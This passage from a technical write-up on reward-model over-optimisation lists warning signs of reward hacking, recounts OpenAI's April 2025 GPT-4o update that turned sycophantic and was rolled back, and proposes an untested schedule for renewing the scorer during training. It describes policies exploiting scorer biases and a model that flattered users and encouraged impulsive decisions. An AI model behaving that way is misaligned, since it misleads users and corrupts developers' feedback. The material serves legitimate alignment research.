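| Scorers in an ensemble disagree more | Movement into outputs that the labels do not settle | Errors that all the scorers share |
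| Answers grow longer | A common scorer bias | Other biases; it also flags answers that are longer for a good reason |
| Openings, words or themes repeat | A policy settling on one rewarded pattern | Exploitation expressed in varied words |
| Accuracy on general benchmarks falls | Damage to abilities that the scorer ignores | Faults in tone, honesty or taste |
| KL rises | Distance from the starting policy | Whether the change is an improvement |

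The benchmark row comes from Oh and colleagues, who used a weak scorer as the judge. Some policies won more than 90% of comparisons under that judge while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Many teams can run such benchmarks at every checkpoint.

KL alone is a poor stopping rule. Wolf and colleagues' first and fourth rounds had very different gold rewards at 200 nats, and D2PO's KL was of the same order of magnitude as that of the gold-only method it outperformed. Rising disagreement can help only if the uncertainty estimate is good. Singhal and colleagues chose one final checkpoint by the scorer's own average score and report that this score tracked the gold reward well, but their scorer had kept learning from gold labels. With a fixed scorer, the checkpoint with the highest average score may be the most over-optimised one.

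### When the human signal misleads: GPT-4o in April 2025

People's immediate reactions can themselves be misleading. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

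Offline evaluations before release were favourable, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release evaluation specifically for sycophancy, and it released the new version because of the positive results.

This case is evidence about scorer bias and monitoring, but not about scarce labels, because feedback was plentiful. More ratings of the same kind would have reinforced the preference for agreeable answers, and similar users might have favored the update again in fresh comparisons. A developer who suspects such a bias needs a separate test for it, such as prompts in which the user is wrong, and a rule that lets a careful reviewer delay a release over doubts about it.

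### An illustrative schedule for 2,000 labels

The following division, which no experiment has tested, gives 30% of the labels to renewal during the run. This share is lower than the 38% to 71% in D2PO's artificial tasks because a scorer for ordinary text probably needs more labels to be useful at the start.

| Stage | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | Train the first scorer on the starting policy's outputs |
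| Before training | 200 | Test the scorer; keep these pairs out of its training throughout |
| Before training | 100 | Compare best-of-16 winners with ordinary outputs |
| During training | 600 | Four checks of 150 labels each |
| After training | 100 | Choose between the last two candidate policies |

The developer first checks the run when the average proxy reward reaches the level that people approved in the best-of-16 comparison, and checks again after each further rise of the same size. Each renewal of the scorer can shift the scale of the scores, so the developer should subtract the score of a fixed reference answer to each prompt before comparing averages.

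In each check, 75 labels compare the current policy with the last accepted version on random prompts, 50 compare random pairs of the current policy's outputs, and 25 compare a top-scoring output with an ordinary one. Each label is first used to test the existing scorer, which has not seen it, and then added to the training data for the next one. By the fourth renewal the scorer has 1,600 training labels, and the 200 reserved pairs show whether it still ranks ordinary outputs correctly.

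Training continues if people choose the new version at least half the time and the scorer's prediction is within 11 points of the actual share, the margin of error for 75 comparisons. If the scorer overestimates the share by more than 11 points, the developer renews the scorer and returns to the last accepted version. If people choose the new version less than 39% of the time, the developer should restart from the original policy with the renewed scorer. If the share is between 39% and 50%, the developer should pause and collect another batch of comparisons from a later check.

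These thresholds will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. A policy that is exactly as good as its predecessor at every check has about a 12% chance of falling below the 39% win-rate threshold at least once in four checks. A policy with a true win rate of 40% has a less than even chance of falling below it in any single check. A doubtful win rate together with a jump in length or repetition, which can be measured without labels, is a stronger reason to stop than either alone.

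After the fourth check, the developer can train a fresh policy from the original starting point with the final scorer, for about as many steps as the first run. The developer then uses the last 100 labels to compare the new policy with the best version already accepted. If the new policy wins fewer than half of these comparisons, the developer keeps the earlier version.
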